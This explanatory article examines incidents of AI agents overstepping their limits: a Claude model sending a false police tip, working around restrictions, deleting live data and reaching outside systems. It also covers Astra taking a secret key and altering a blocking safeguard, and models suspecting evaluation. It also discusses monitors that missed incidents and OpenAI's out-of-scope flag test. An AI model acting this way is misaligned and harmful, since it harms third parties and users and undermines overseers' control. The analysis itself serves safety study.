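The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic could not withdraw the tip. If the spam filter had let it through, investigators might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

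The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. On another government website, a model submitted forms when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

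Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete the task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified the government agencies involved, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

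### What caused the damage

All three agents had more access than their tasks required. Building a front end does not require permission to delete live records, and suggesting which emails to delete requires only permission to read them. An agent can practise web tasks without being able to send a form to the police. Operator also had unnecessary access to a saved credit card, without which it could not have bought the eggs.

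The instructions failed in different ways. Anthropic could probably have prevented the tip by adding one sentence about forms. Yue had written the necessary sentence but needed to keep it where compaction would not remove it. Lemkin's instruction was clear, and the agent cited it after breaking it, so clearer wording would probably not have helped.

People also wrongly assumed that tests were harmless. Anthropic's example tasks were practice for the model, but they used real websites. The same mistake led to four incidents that were more serious, in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Yue's test inbox was harmless, but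 it was too small to trigger compaction, so it gave her confidence that was not justified for her real inbox.

Pressing on when blocked is the clearest cause of Anthropic's workarounds. It may also have contributed to Lemkin's loss, if the agent really did react to empty query results by trying something drastic. It does not explain the false police tip, because nothing was blocking the model.

Detection took minutes in Yue's case and nearly twelve weeks for the false tip. One of the four hacking incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, from January 2026 until Anthropic found it in August. The company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts (its records of the models' runs) for such cases, but that search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no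 other case of similar severity.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

A developer can prevent many of these errors without making the agent any wiser. The table compares five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Lemkin's database | Yue's inbox | The police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test copy | The agent deletes a copy and the live data survive | A copy as large as the real inbox could reveal the problem first | The form leads nowhere |
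| Narrow permissions | The agent cannot delete live records | The agent can read emails but not delete them | The browser blocks all form submissions |
| Backup | Lemkin restores the data, as he did | Yue restores the emails | No help, because the police have the tip |
| Delay before deletion | Lemkin can cancel if he returns in time | Yue cancels within minutes | A delay before sending helps only if someone reviews the form |
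| Log that the agent cannot edit | Shows what happened without relying on the agent | Shows which emails to restore | Allows earlier detection if someone reads it |

Narrow permissions are the only safeguard here that would have prevented all three incidents, even with nobody watching. They also make the agent less useful. If Yue's agent could only read her emails, she would have to delete them herself.

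The program that runs the agent could solve this by keeping the approvals outside the model's memory. The agent would submit a list of emails to delete. Once Yue approved it, the program would let the agent trash only those emails. Even if the agent then lost the whole conversation from memory, it couldn't delete anything else. Yue would still have to read the list, and users of Claude's permission prompts often approved requests they should have refused.

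Whether someone can undo an action depends on the software as well as the action. Deleting a record does little lasting harm if the database has a recent checkpoint, but the deletion is permanent without one. Submitting a form sends information to someone else, and restoring the sender's computer does not undo that.

Even when Replit's rollback works, it discards everything that happened after the checkpoint. If Lemkin's app had been taking customer orders for a week since the last checkpoint, restoring the contacts would have deleted those orders. A backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it along with the original.

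Anthropic has added a safeguard that relies on a classifier's judgement rather than the agent's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the classifier, which checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can cover situations that no fixed rule anticipated, but it can also miss some. A rule blocking every form in the browser would have stopped the police tip even if a classifier had missed it.

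### Why incidents are not rates

These cases show what can happen but not how often it does, because nobody has published how many inboxes OpenClaw sorted without trouble or how many databases Replit's agent left intact. One failure in a thousand similar runs would imply a much higher risk than one in ten million.

The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. The press covers a safety researcher losing control of her own agent rather than an agent tidying an inbox properly. But many mistakes are never reported, such as when an agent deletes three emails that their owner has forgotten.

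Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, or 21% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%). The institute had given the model a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse, so this rate is a poor guide to how often agents would take such actions in routine work such as filing expense claims.

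Anthropic's large scan, by contrast, makes the risk look smaller than it was for runs with internet access. It found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but it deliberately included huge numbers of runs in which the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system.

### What a test result of 0% supports

OpenAI has tested whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. It built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which difficult hacking exercises played a central part. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark where a model must break into an assigned system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag".

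OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at its highest reasoning setting. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed, but it did not go after the second flag.

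A drop from about half to zero on the same problems is strong evidence that Astra behaves better in this situation. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate the test, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to pass it. However, Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

How much a zero rules out depends partly on the number of runs. If a model breaks the rules with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no violations is

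(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which suggests the test had at least 400 runs. With 400 runs and no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The limit is less certain than this because runs on the same problems are not fully independent.

A larger test would lower that limit but would not show how Astra behaves in other situations. The same model did worse elsewhere.

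| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Runs or tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test with a second flag | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated hacking, rules that did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| The same, with rules that more explicitly disallowed it | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| OpenAI's simulated internal coding work, serious misbehaviour | 34 of 54,218 (0.06%) |

The institute's simulations made internet access look accidentally left on, much as in Anthropic's real incidents. More explicit rules prevented nearly all the violations, but a user cannot list every forbidden action in advance. In the coding simulation, Astra took a secret key from a running service without permission and, in another case, changed a safeguard that was blocking a release. Sol had 73 serious cases on the same tasks, so Astra improved there too, but only by about half.

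Astra may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considered low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about the model's alignment. A model that suspects a test could also act more recklessly. The institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions on real systems.

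OpenAI cautions that the zero result does not show that Astra would respect every real-world boundary. The test covers only two planted services during very difficult hacking problems. It measures whether a model presses on when it cannot do its task, which is relevant to Anthropic's workarounds, but not whether an agent keeps an instruction through compaction, as Yue's agent needed to, or recognises that an ordinary web form goes to the police.

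The coding simulation is closer to everyday work, although OpenAI warns that it does not directly measure safety outside the company. If the simulation's rate held elsewhere, a business giving Astra 10,000 tasks a day would see about six serious cases daily, so it would still have good reason to deny the agent access to its live database.
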